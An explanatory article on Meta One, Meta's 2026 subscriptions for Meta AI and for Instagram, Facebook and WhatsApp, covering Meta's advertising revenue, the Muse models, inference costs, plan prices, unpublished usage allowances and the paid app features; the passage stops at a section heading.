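# Meta One: Meta's first paid subscriptions for its Meta AI chatbot

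## What is Meta AI, and how did Meta earn money before it charged for it?

Meta One is the brand name for monthly subscriptions sold by Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It includes Meta's first paid consumer plans for Meta AI, its general chatbot. Meta announced those plans on 27 May 2026 and kept a free version. Until then, advertising covered the cost of Meta AI, as it covered nearly everything else Meta did.

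### Free apps and paid adverts

Meta lets people use its apps for free and sells advertisers space among the posts and videos they see. Advertisers bid for this space in an auction, and Meta's income depends on how many adverts it shows and the price of each. For the second quarter of 2026 (April to June), Meta (2026) reported showing 14% more adverts than a year earlier, at an average price 12% higher. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue that quarter. On an average day in June, 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps.

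The proportions barely change between periods. Meta (2026) reported almost the same split for all of 2025, and the third-quarter totals in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) match it. The figures for that quarter's smaller revenue lines come from a Chinese translation of Meta's October earnings call, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), on the financial news site 东方财富网.

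| Revenue, $ billion | Whole of 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts | 196.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Other revenue | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Reality Labs (headsets and smart glasses) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 201.0 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Adverts as a share of the total | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Meta reports the non-advertising income from its apps as "other revenue." This covers subscriptions, including any money from Meta One, and the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp.

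Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter came to about $16.50 per daily user, or $5.50 a month. That is a world average, and revenue per user varies widely. On the October call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said an average user in the United States brings in hundreds of dollars a year, according to the translation 东方财富网 carried. Even at $200 a year, an American who pays Meta nothing brings in more than $16 a month.

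AI was already earning Meta money through advertising before Meta charged anyone for it. Meta uses AI models to decide which posts and adverts each person sees, and better matching makes an advert worth more to the company that buys it. On the July 2026 earnings call, the finance chief, Susan Li, credited a set of improved models with 8.3% more clicks on Facebook adverts and with 15.7% more "conversions", meaning purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants (Meta, 2026). These are the company's own measurements, and they concern the models that pick adverts, not the chatbot. They still matter for judging the subscriptions, because a large part of Meta's AI work can pay for itself without any subscribers.

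### The chatbot and its audience

Meta launched Meta AI in the United States in September 2023, inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and gave it a separate app in April 2025. It is also available on the website meta.ai, in Facebook and Threads, and through Meta's smart glasses. Many people come across it without looking for it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the assistant appears in search bars, group chats and posts, and how a user can tap its icon in a group chat to get a private answer about what the group is discussing. It answers questions, makes images, interprets photographs, finds things to buy and builds small websites or games from a description. The app and meta.ai offer an Instant mode for quick replies and a Thinking mode that uses more computation before answering.

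Zuckerberg told investors in July that people use Meta AI most on WhatsApp. This is unsurprising for a chatbot, since WhatsApp users are already typing messages.

The latest absolute figure for Meta AI's use is more than a billion people a month, which the software company VectorShift quotes from Meta's earnings call of 29 October 2025. Since then Meta has given growth rates. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that the number of people using the assistant each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it that spring, and in October he said that the time each person spent with it had doubled since April. There is no published starting figure for daily use, so the 60% rise cannot be converted into a number of people. Meta also wrote in May that the new Meta AI was "reaching billions of people across our apps", which probably refers to the audience of the apps that contain it.

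A monthly count also includes people who asked one question as well as people who ask fifty a day, and only the second group are likely customers. In a survey behind EMARKETER's *Meta AI's paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption*, nine in ten US internet users had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3% had tried it. Some may have used it in a search bar without realizing it, and the survey excludes other countries, where WhatsApp is much stronger. Even so, Meta is in a weak position to charge a monthly fee in the United States, where most internet users know about Meta AI but have never tried it.

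### The Muse models and the laboratory that makes them

Until April 2026, Meta AI ran on Llama, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Llama had a middling reception from users and in independent rankings. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta was also accused of manipulating test results for an earlier model, and that a Meta executive denied in April 2025 that the company had trained on test questions.

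Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the organisation. In mid-2025 Meta set up a research unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta then spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the unit. Its head, Alexandr Wang, had run Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. He came to Meta as part of a $14 billion investment deal with Scale AI, according to the news site ForkLog. The overhaul was meant to help Meta keep pace with rivals, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

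The unit released its first product, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It replaced Llama in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai the same day, and Meta extended it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger over the following weeks. Unlike Llama, Muse Spark is a closed model, so outsiders cannot download it and run it themselves. Meta built it to be "small and fast by design", which suits a company that has to serve a free chatbot to a very large audience.

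An updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July, and Zuckerberg stressed its "very low cost". Fortune noted that it still trailed the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, on one measure of coding ability. Muse Image, which generates pictures, came out at about the same time.

Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 in a bid to match the leading AI companies. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model yet. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) called the launch an important test of Meta's investments in AI. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) described Muse Wonder as "our first frontier model", which suggests that Muse Spark, the model behind the chatbot when Meta began charging for it in May, was not one. Muse Wonder went first to software developers. According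 to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, it was to come next to the Muse agent, a separate assistant that carries out tasks for its user, where subscribers would get it before anyone else.

### Why a chatbot costs more as people use it more

AI costs Meta money at two stages, training and inference. Training a model is a large fixed cost, as Zuckerberg told investors in October. Meta pays it whether ten people or a billion use the model. Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer, image or video, and it takes computing time on every request. Much of the money for both goes into capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them. Meta's capital expenditure was $31.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

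Meta also uses AI in its social feeds, but there it can spread some of the cost across many users. Li said in July that Meta runs every public Instagram post through a language model to work out its topic and tone. It can do this once per post and reuse the result for everyone who sees it. Choosing what to show each viewer takes more computing, but people who scroll for longer also see more adverts, so their extra use brings in more money.

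A chatbot's answer is usually useful to one person, once. The model produces it piece by piece and runs a new calculation for each piece, so a long answer costs more than a short one. Thinking mode raises the cost because the model works through the problem before it replies. So does a feature Meta introduced with Muse Spark, in which the chatbot starts several "subagents" at once to work on parts of a question, such as the itinerary and the children's activities for a family holiday. Images take more computing than ordinary text replies, and video takes even more.

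Meta does not publish what a request costs it, so the costs in this example are invented. Suppose a short text answer cost a tenth of a cent and a short video ten cents. Someone who asked a hundred questions a month would cost Meta ten cents, far less than the $5.50 that the average user brings in from adverts, but someone who made a hundred videos would cost $10, almost twice that income. The average cost per user could be well below advertising income even if a small group of heavy users accounted for most of the total, which is why a company in Meta's position would cap costly uses and sell a higher cap before it considered charging everyone.

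Besides electricity and wear on chips, a free video costs Meta the rent it could have charged other companies for the same machines. Zuckerberg said in July that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that other companies were offering to rent Meta's capacity at well above what Meta had paid for it.

Tom's Guide (2026) explained the commercial logic in January, four months before the subscriptions appeared. As AI features move into everyday products, the cost of serving each user rises, and optional subscriptions would let Meta recover some of it while keeping the main apps free. A fair objection is that inference keeps getting cheaper. Zuckerberg expects the computing efficiency of the Muse agent, which is expensive to run, to improve more than tenfold within a year. If the chatbot sees similar gains, Meta could afford to serve today's heavy users. But people also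 tend to use a cheaper tool for more demanding tasks, and nobody outside Meta can say which effect is larger.

### Meta Verified, the earlier subscription

Meta had sold subscriptions before, but they required little computing. In February 2023 it introduced Meta Verified on Facebook and Instagram, starting in Australia and New Zealand and reaching the United States the following month. It cost $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 through the phone apps, where Apple and Google take a commission. Subscribers proved their identity with an official document and received a blue badge, monitoring for accounts that impersonated them, and help from a person with account problems. The subscription included no AI use and appealed mainly to people with a public following to protect.

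Meta does not report what Meta Verified earns. The marketing news site PPC Land puts Meta's "other revenue" at $690 million for the third quarter of 2025, up 59% from a year earlier, and names WhatsApp's paid messaging and Meta Verified as its main sources. This category made up 1.3% of the company's total revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it had passed $1 billion for the first time. Very little of that can have come from the AI plans, which Meta announced about a month before the quarter ended on 30 June.

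## What did Meta announce in May 2026?

On Wednesday 27 May 2026, Meta announced three groups of subscriptions. The first offered extra features in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and began rolling out worldwide that week. The second offered more use of Meta AI, and Meta planned to test it in three countries the following month. The third was for creators and businesses, with tests due to start within days in a different set of countries. Many news reports did not clearly separate the three, so a reader could easily conclude that Meta had begun charging for its chatbot worldwide that day.

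### The plan Meta confirmed in January

Meta had confirmed four months earlier that it would try charging for features. According to Vice's *Would You Pay to Use Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp?* (2026), the company issued no press release and only commented for a story that the technology site TechCrunch published on 26 January. Sharecast News (2026) quotes a spokesperson's promise that paying users could "unlock more productivity and creativity". Meta said the trials would come within months but gave no prices or start date.

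Ananthu C U (2026) reports in *Meta to test paid subscriptions with AI features across Instagram, Facebook* that Meta planned to keep its core apps free, give each app its own paid features, and experiment with different bundles. The new plans would be separate from Meta Verified, the identity badge Meta already sold.

Meta also planned to charge for extra video creation in Vibes, a short-video feature of the Meta AI app that had been free until then, and to include Manus in its paid offerings. Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out whole tasks, such as coding an app or preparing a quarterly budget, with little supervision. Meta had announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company behind Manus for a reported $2 billion. It intended to build Manus into its own products and keep selling it separately to businesses.

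In May, Meta kept most of its January plan. The core apps stayed free, each had its own paid features, and Meta Verified remained a separate product. Paid video creation was broader than in the Vibes plan, because the new AI tiers covered images and video across Meta's apps.

The AI startup Manus was missing from the announcement. On 27 April, exactly a month before the launch, China's main planning agency banned Meta's purchase of Manus and told all parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the agency did not explain its decision. Manus was based in Singapore but had Chinese roots, and Beijing had been investigating the deal since January. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution". The deal was apparently already complete, since Manus's website described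 the company as part of Meta.

Meta therefore launched its paid AI plans while under orders to give up Manus, the agent it had meant to sell with them. In a Bloomberg interview, republished as The Star's *Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending* (2026), Meta's head of subscriptions, Helen Ma, said only that the company hoped to sell access to AI agents in the future. The Chinese ban is the obvious explanation for the lack of an agent in the plans, although the published interview does not mention it. In August, TechNode's *Manus says it will resume operating as an independent company* (2026) reported that Manus had separated from Meta.

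The loss of Manus made the May offer less ambitious than the January one. An agent that prepares a budget is a new service, and some people who had never wanted a chatbot subscription might pay for it. Without it, Meta was mainly selling more of what Meta AI already did for free, which would appeal only to heavy users.

### What Naomi Gleit said

Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, announced the subscriptions in a video on Instagram. She said Meta was "starting to roll out" Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, with features "that our community already loves". The Keyword traces the plans to a test of Instagram Plus, reported in March and priced at about $2 a month, and a similar test on WhatsApp in April.

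Gleit was more tentative about everything else. "You may see us testing subscriptions under the name Meta One," she said, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Meta launches paid subscriptions across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp*, and she added that the company was still "testing and learning". Meta AI users would get "more capacity, bigger, more complex requests, and more room to create". Creators and businesses would get tools to "enhance presence, supercharge content, automate tasks, and protect your brand". The video's caption described the app subscriptions as "rolling out globally" and more plans for professionals and for "Meta AI power users" as still to come.

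She said Meta One would eventually be "the one place that brings our subscriptions together", according to Fox 5 NY's *Meta unveils subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp*. Salazar (2026), in *Meta rolls out subscription plans across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp*, quotes another line from the announcement: "This is just the beginning, with a lot more value to come."

A company spokesperson described the AI tiers to Bloomberg. Meta One Plus, at $7.99 a month, was for people who often made images and videos with Meta AI or relied on it for extended reasoning. Meta One Premium, at $19.99 a month, had the same features but allowed more use of them in a given period.

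Meta AI itself would stay free, but *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta would cap heavy use of certain features. Meta declined to tell Bloomberg where the caps were. This weakens the promise considerably, because Meta could lower an unpublished cap while keeping the chatbot free, and outsiders would struggle to show that anything had changed.

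### Three launches at three different stages

The prices and places below come mainly from Tolomia. The Keyword reports that the tests for creators and businesses were due to begin that week.

| Subscription | US dollars a month | Stage on 27 May 2026 | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram Plus | 3.99 | Rollout beginning | Worldwide |
| Facebook Plus | 3.99 | Rollout beginning | Worldwide |
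| WhatsApp Plus | 2.99 | Rollout beginning | Worldwide |
| Meta One Plus (more AI use) | 7.99 | Test planned for June | Singapore, Guatemala, Bolivia |
| Meta One Premium (most AI use) | 19.99 | Test planned for June | Singapore, Guatemala, Bolivia |
| Meta One Essential (creators and businesses) | 14.99 | Test due that week | Markets including Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh |
| Meta One Advanced (creators and businesses) | 49.99 | Test due that week | Markets including Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh |

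The worldwide rollout was probably gradual. The Keyword said the app subscriptions were already available globally, but Fox 5 NY expected them to begin reaching users over the coming weeks, which fits better with Gleit's "starting to roll out". AdNews' *Meta launches paid subscriptions* (2026) reported that the launch covered only the United States, which contradicts Meta's own caption. AdNews may have made this mistake because Meta gave the prices in US dollars.

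The names made the confusion worse, as the writer M.G. Siegler complained in *Meta's Premium Branding Mess*. Instagram Plus sells extra features in one app, while Meta One Plus sells AI use. Reports also differed on what "Meta One" covered. Bloomberg wrote that Meta had already rebranded all its subscriptions under that name, but Gleit had said this would happen eventually. Android Central's *Meta unveils app subscriptions* followed Gleit's version and used the name only for the four plans still to be tested.

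Ma told Bloomberg that anyone who bought a Meta AI subscription would also get the paid features of the individual apps. Someone in Singapore who signed up for Meta One Plus would therefore get Instagram Plus as well. The AI plan was not yet available in France, but people there could buy Instagram Plus separately once it arrived.

### When the first AI subscribers could pay

Reports from the week of the launch differ on whether the AI plans were already on sale. Bloomberg wrote that the Meta AI subscription "is rolling out" in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, and The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* used similar words. Tolomia, The Keyword and The Decoder's *Meta One* reported that testing would start the next month, June.

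June is the better answer because it is a specific date, whereas "rolling out" can loosely describe a newly announced plan. It also fits Gleit's remark that people "may see" Meta testing these subscriptions. Fortune likewise distinguished a rollout for the apps from "a test" for the chatbot. The number of outlets that gave the June date is weak evidence, though, because Marketing-Interactive attributed it to other media reports and several of the others may have taken it from the same original story.

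None of these reports gives the date when customers could first pay. It was probably no later than early July, when Meta was telling owners of its AI glasses what a Premium subscription would add. Social Media Today reports that the benefits included more use of "conversation focus", which amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to in a noisy place. Meta would have had little reason to advertise those benefits if nobody could buy the plan. The first payments for Meta AI therefore most likely came in June 2026, from a small number of people. On a help page updated over the summer, Meta still described Meta One as "in limited testing" and said that it "isn't available everywhere yet".

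### Why Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia?

Meta gave no reason for choosing these three countries in any of this coverage. Bloomberg reported only that the company would start there and planned to add more. The Next Web and The Keyword both interpreted the low price of Meta One Plus as a bet that people would pay a little for AI inside apps they already used, but neither tried to explain the choice of countries.

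Any explanation for the choice of Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia is therefore a guess. All three have small populations by Meta's standards, so a badly chosen price or usage cap would affect few people, and Meta could correct it before a larger launch. Incomes are far higher in Singapore than in the other two, so if Meta charged similar prices in all three, it could learn how much demand depends on income. It would learn less about the United States, where advertising brings in much more per user and rival chatbots compete hard for subscribers.

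### How investors reacted

Meta's shares were slightly down on 27 May before the announcement. Bloomberg reported that they then "jumped more than 3% on the news", but were still roughly 4% lower than at the start of the year. Investors had been uneasy about the cost of AI since April, when Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure. The Next Web interpreted the share price increase as a sign that investors saw paid AI as a credible way to recover some of that money.

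That reading may be right, but the rise was oddly large. A 3% gain adds tens of billions of dollars to Meta's value. The inexpensive app features and the test of AI plans in three small markets announced that day could not bring in anything close to that sum for years. Investors who bought because of the subscriptions must have been betting on a much wider launch.

Stocktwits' *Is Meta's Next Big Bet Cloud Computing?* covered the rally together with other news for investors, a hint from Zuckerberg that Meta might enter cloud computing, renting out computing power to other companies. That would be another way to earn money from Meta's data centres, without relying on people to pay for a chatbot. The timing Bloomberg described suggests that the subscriptions had some effect on the share price, but one day's trading is not enough to separate that effect from interest in the cloud business.

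## What does a subscriber get, and how is use limited?

The $7.99 plan, which Meta later renamed Meta One Core, combines extra AI use with the three app subscriptions. Meta says the $19.99 Premium plan includes everything in Core, with an "expanded" AI allowance.

The extra AI use is mainly for making and editing images and videos, in the Meta AI chatbot and in Meta's other apps. Ammon News' *Meta expands subscription push with new AI-focused plans* (2026) gives the example of Restyle, an AI editing tool on Instagram. The listed benefits don't include quick text questions, so someone who uses Meta AI only for those gets little from either plan's AI benefits.

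### Daily limits for free users, monthly allowances for subscribers

Meta limits free users' daily use of its costly features. Someone who reaches the limit can subscribe or wait for it to refresh.

Subscribers get an AI allowance for a whole billing cycle, starting on the date they sign up. In Meta's example, a person who subscribes on 15 January pays again on 15 February and 15 March. The allowance refills on the same dates, and anything left over doesn't carry over to the next cycle.

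All the profiles a person has linked in Accounts Center, Meta's settings area for managing several accounts together, share one allowance. The benefits apply only to linked accounts, so Meta advises Premium subscribers to add all their profiles to the same Accounts Center. Subscribers cannot give, sell or transfer their usage to anyone else, and it has no cash value.

When a paid allowance runs out, Meta tells the subscriber to wait for the next billing cycle, which could be nearly a month away. It doesn't mention a way to buy more use before then. A Core subscriber could presumably upgrade to Premium, which has a larger allowance, but Meta doesn't say whether earlier use would count against the new allowance.

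It is also unclear from Meta's help pages whether subscribers who run out get the free daily limit back. Read literally, Meta's instruction to wait for the next cycle means that they don't. A paying customer could then go three weeks without making a picture while free users made a few every day. That would be strange, and Meta may well let subscribers fall back on the free limit.

A subscriber who cancels keeps the app features and any remaining AI usage until the billing cycle ends, so they probably cannot get a fresh allowance early by cancelling and signing up again. Meta gives no refund unless the law requires one. It advises people to cancel at least 24 hours before the cycle ends to avoid another charge. Deleting the app does not cancel the subscription.

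### An example: a week of heavy video-making

Suppose someone wants to make 20 short videos a day for a week, starting on 15 October, and then as many as possible until the middle of November. Assume free users can make 3 videos a day, while Core subscribers can make 100 and Premium subscribers 300 per billing cycle. These limits are invented for illustration, and the real ones could be far higher or lower.

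| Plan | Illustrative limit | Videos made 15–21 October | Most the person could make by 14 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 3 a day | 21 | 93 |
| Meta One Core | 100 a cycle | 100 | 100 |
| Meta One Premium | 300 a cycle | 140 | 300 |

The free user gets 21 of the 140 videos they wanted that week. The Core subscriber gets all the videos they want for five days, runs out on the evening of 19 October and waits 26 days for the next refill on 15 November. The Premium subscriber finishes the week with 160 videos left and loses any still unused on 15 November.

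Over the whole month, the free user can make almost as many videos as the Core subscriber, though this near-tie depends on the numbers chosen here. A daily limit spreads use out, and anyone who skips a day loses that day's allowance, whereas a monthly allowance lets people do a lot of work at once. A subscription therefore suits someone with an occasional large project better than someone who makes a picture or two most days.

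It is unclear whether Meta restores the free limit after a paid allowance runs out. If it does, the Core subscriber could make another 78 videos during those 26 days, for a total of 178.

The monthly allowance caps what each subscriber can cost Meta. Because unused allowance does not roll over, subscribers cannot save up several months' worth and use it all in one week. Meta also keeps the full fee from subscribers who use only a fraction of their allowance.

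### Why images, videos and hard questions cost more

Most image generators start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture appears. Each step runs the model over the whole picture, and a single image can take dozens of steps. Meta describes Muse Image as a reasoning model that plans the layout before it draws, which adds more computation.

At 24 frames a second, a five-second clip has 120 frames. Generators usually compress neighbouring frames and process them together, so the clip takes less than 120 times as much computation as one image. But the model has to keep faces, lighting and movement consistent throughout. In many designs it does this by comparing every part of the clip with every other part, so doubling the length more than doubles the computation for those comparisons.

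Most of the extra computing for a hard question goes into text that the user never reads. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. In a mode such as Thinking, the model first writes out its working, perhaps trying several approaches and checking them, and then gives a much shorter answer. The hidden tokens take computing time just as the visible ones do.

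The prices Meta charges software developers for its Muse models give a rough idea of how the costs of images and text compare. Developers pay one cent per image and $4.25 per million output tokens for text from Muse Spark. One image therefore costs the same as about 2,350 tokens, or roughly 1,750 words. *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* (2026), by the software company eesel AI, reports that developers also pay the output price for hidden reasoning tokens.

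The table applies these prices to four requests. It leaves out the small charge for reading the question, and its token counts for the two ordinary answers are illustrative. The limit on reply length comes from *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article about the launch of Muse Spark 1.1.

| Request | What the model produces | Developer price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short text answer | 200 tokens | 0.09 cents |
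| Image | One image | 1 cent |
| Short answer after long reasoning | 200 visible and 5,000 hidden tokens | 2.2 cents |
| Longest reply that Muse Spark 1.1 allows | 131,072 tokens | 56 cents |

On these figures, an image costs about 12 times as much as a short answer, and the question that needs long reasoning about 26 times as much. The amount of reasoning varies greatly between questions, so some difficult ones would cost less than an image and others far more. Muse Spark 1.1 gives developers six reasoning settings, from none to "xhigh".

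Meta's computing costs could be quite different from these prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* presents Meta as a low-cost competitor to other AI developers, so Meta may be accepting thin margins, or even losses, to win customers. Meta lists no developer price for making videos alongside the others, though video is probably the most expensive of the three features.

### Is Thinking mode still a paid benefit?

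The plans Meta announced in May included more use of Thinking mode. The Next Web reported that free users who relied on the chatbot's more demanding reasoning would eventually reach a limit that only subscribers could exceed. According to the help page that still uses the name Meta One Plus, subscribers get more access to Thinking mode, but only in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai.

Meta's descriptions of the later plans, Core and Premium, mention more use of "advanced image and video models" but not Thinking mode. Meta introduces images and video with the words "such as", so the plans could still include extra reasoning. But Meta had listed Thinking mode separately before, and it would have good reason to mention it if it were still selling more of it. Meta has most likely stopped selling extra Thinking mode as a benefit of these two plans.

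It is unclear from this whether free users still face a limit on Thinking mode. The mode has been free since Meta introduced it in April, and Meta may have removed the cap, raised it so high that few people notice, or kept it and stopped advertising a subscription as a way around it. One possible reason for the change is that people tend to make pictures in batches but ask hard questions one at a time. If so, reasoning would add less to Meta's total costs than its cost per request suggests. Anyone considering a subscription for harder questions can check whether Thinking mode is in the list of benefits that Meta shows before payment.

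### Allowances without numbers

Meta's help pages do not give the size of the free limit or of either paid allowance. Meta's overview of its plans lists "more" AI usage for Core and "expanded" usage for Premium, while the four plans for creators offer "more", "even more", "expanded" and "maximum" usage. The overview gives exact figures for other benefits, such as 3 terabytes of cloud storage or a page with up to 20 links.

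Without numbers, a buyer cannot compare the two consumer plans. Premium costs two and a half times as much as Core, but its allowance could be two or ten times as large. A buyer also cannot tell whether images and videos use up one shared allowance, or how many images one video counts as. Meta also warns that the benefits of a plan "may change over time".

At the developer price of one cent per image, $7.99 would buy 799 images and $19.99 would buy 1,999. Someone who makes 100 images a month would use about a dollar's worth. Meta could offer fewer than 799 images with Core, because the fee also covers the app subscriptions and any commission to Apple or Google, or more, because many subscribers will use only part of their allowance.

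Meta has some reason to avoid fixed limits, since a long video costs more to make than a short one and a new model can change the cost of both. But it did state a limit for the Muse agent. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* reports that free users got 100 million tokens a week, a figure Zuckerberg posted on Threads. Gizmodo's writer had the agent build several games, a website and 50 versions of a tune. He then asked how much of the allowance was gone and was told about 6%, along with the date of the next reset.

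A percentage like that would help Core and Premium subscribers even if Meta never disclosed the total. Meta's instructions for checking a subscription lead to a screen with its status, renewal date and payment method, and do not mention a usage meter. The apps may show more than this, and Meta promises to list the available benefits during sign-up. Some first-time subscribers can get a free trial, which may be the best way to find out whether the allowance is big enough. They would need to cancel before the first charge to avoid paying.

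### The three-hour limit on AI glasses

In summer 2026 Meta published a limit on the use of conversation focus, the voice-amplifying feature of its AI glasses, but suspended the limit within weeks. Until then the feature had been free in an early-access programme in the United States and Canada. On 29 June, Meta announced in its *AI glasses release notes* (2026) that the feature would gradually reach 21 countries.

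A support page then set out monthly limits, which would apply even to people who paid, as Digital Trends' *Meta will now charge you for the best AI feature* pointed out. Thurrott's *Meta Introduces Monthly Usage Limit for an Accessibility Feature* reports that owners would get 3 hours a month free and Premium subscribers 15, with no rollover of unused hours. Over a 30-day month, that averages 6 minutes a day for free or 30 minutes a day for $19.99 a month.

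The cost of computing cannot explain this limit, because Conversation focus runs entirely on the glasses, without an internet connection, and an extra hour of use puts no load on Meta's data centres. Android Authority's *Meta now wants you to pay for this smart glasses feature* objected that Meta was restricting hardware its customers had already bought, and warned that other on-device features could be restricted too.

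Meta soon backed down, at least temporarily. On 25 July, *Meta walks back limits for its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature* (Chen, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was "still exploring all our options for the best approach". Two days later, *Meta hits pause on controversial smart glasses subscription plans* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that Meta had paused the "subscription test" in response to feedback and would keep the feature free through early access.

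The spokesperson, Tyler Yee, also explained why Meta wanted to charge. He said Meta sells the glasses at "accessible prices" and "some premium features will be subscription-based over time", with heavy users paying for expanded use. By his account, the subscription helps pay for cheap hardware and future development. Recovering the cost of computing is therefore not the purpose of every usage limit at Meta, though it explains the limits on images and videos well.

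The episode also shows that publishing a limit is commercially risky, because glasses owners could immediately see how little three hours a month was. That may encourage Meta to keep its image and video allowances vague, though it was already withholding those figures in May.

Meta's current description of Premium includes no benefit for glasses. Meta's *How to use conversation focus on AI glasses* lists conversation focus as free, but only through early access in the United States and Canada, so the expansion to 21 countries seems to have stopped or been reversed. Meta adds that the feature "may require a paid subscription in the future".

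## What do Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus sell?

The three app subscriptions add features to apps that remain free to use. In the United States, Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost $3.99 a month each, and WhatsApp Plus costs $2.99. *メタ、新サブスク「Meta One」開始 Instagram・WhatsApp横断でAI機能を拡張* (J-CAST ニュース, 2026) listed the same prices in September, and *Instagram Plus* (Rodrigue, 2026) still listed $3.99 for Instagram in mid-October. The three subscriptions cost $10.97 a month when bought separately, more than the $7.99 Core bundle that later included them.

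Most of the paid features on Instagram and Facebook involve stories, which are photos or short videos that normally disappear after 24 hours. Stories appear in a row, called the tray, at the top of the app. Anyone who posts a story can see a list of the accounts that viewed it. Several of the paid features give subscribers more information about the people on that list, and one lets subscribers view other people's stories without appearing on their lists.

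### The features in each app

Instagram Plus launched with 11 features, according to *Introducing Instagram Plus*, a company announcement republished by WebWire. RinggitPlus' *WhatsApp, Instagram, And Facebook Plus Plans Are Now Live* reports that Facebook Plus offers several of the same features on Facebook and Messenger. WhatsApp Plus mainly lets users change how the app looks and sounds.

| Feature | What it does | Where |
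| --- | --- | --- |
| Story Preview | Shows a story without adding the subscriber to its viewer list | Instagram, Facebook |
| Rewatch count | Gives the total number of times people replayed a story | Instagram, Facebook |
| Viewer search | Finds a particular person in a story's viewer list | Instagram, Facebook |
| Longer stories | Keeps a story up for 48 hours | Instagram, Facebook |
| Animated reactions | Sends a moving reaction to a friend's story | Instagram, Facebook |
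| Story Spotlight | Moves one story a week to the front of friends' trays | Instagram |
| Extra audience lists | Lets the subscriber choose which group sees each story | Instagram |
| Posting only to the profile | Adds a post without showing it in friends' feeds | Instagram |
| Profile changes | Offers new fonts for the bio and up to six pinned posts | Instagram |
| Custom app icon | Changes the app's picture on the phone's home screen | All three |
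| Themes, ringtones and stickers | Change the app's colours and sounds and add animated stickers | WhatsApp |
| More pinned chats | Keeps up to 20 chats at the top of the list, instead of 3 | WhatsApp |

Instagram's animated reactions, called Super Hearts, burst across the screen, and Instagram promotes them as a way to stand out in a friend's inbox. The audience lists extend Close Friends, a free feature that gives each user one list for sharing stories with a smaller group. Subscribers can set up separate lists for family, colleagues and friends.

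Meta has kept adding features to Instagram Plus. *Instagram Plus 2026* (Kata, 2026) lists new fonts for stories and private messages, alerts when chosen people watch a story, and Message Preview, which lets subscribers read a private message without sending a "seen" notice. Subscribers can also see when each person viewed their story.

In July, Fact Crescendo's *No, Instagram Does Not Let Users See Who Rewatched Their Stories* (2026) found that the rewatch count gives only a total, contrary to viral posts claiming that it would reveal who had replayed a story. Viewing times may since have made it possible to identify those people. La Vie Zine's *Instagram’s new $3.99 ‘Plus’ subscription slammed as a ‘new low’* (2026) reports that a viewer's time updates when that person comes back to the story. If so, a subscriber could work out who had returned by checking the list twice. A subscriber could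 also share a story with a list of one person, if Instagram allows such a short list, and know that every replay was that person's.

On WhatsApp, only the subscriber sees the new themes, but everyone in a chat sees the animated stickers. Techlomedia's *WhatsApp Plus starts rolling out with premium themes, stickers and more* (2026) notes that people without a subscription also see the full-screen effects some stickers have, so the stickers also advertise WhatsApp Plus. Subscribers can choose from 18 theme colours, according to Raval's *WhatsApp Plus rolls out with premium customization features in select markets*. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp Plus is rolling out premium features to iOS users* describes 10 new ringtones, such as Flutter and Carnival, and settings that apply to a whole list of chats, so a subscriber could, for example, give every work contact the same ringtone.

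WhatsApp later began letting some subscribers replace the six emoji it offers as quick reactions to a message. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp Plus gets custom emoji reactions on Android* reports that other users can see this setting but must subscribe to change it.

People can subscribe to WhatsApp Plus at 13, according to iGeeksBlog's *WhatsApp Plus explained*, whereas Meta generally requires Core subscribers to be adults. Kata warns that unofficial, modified versions of Instagram have used the name "Instagram Plus" for years and can put an account at risk.

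### Tests in March and April, launch in May and June

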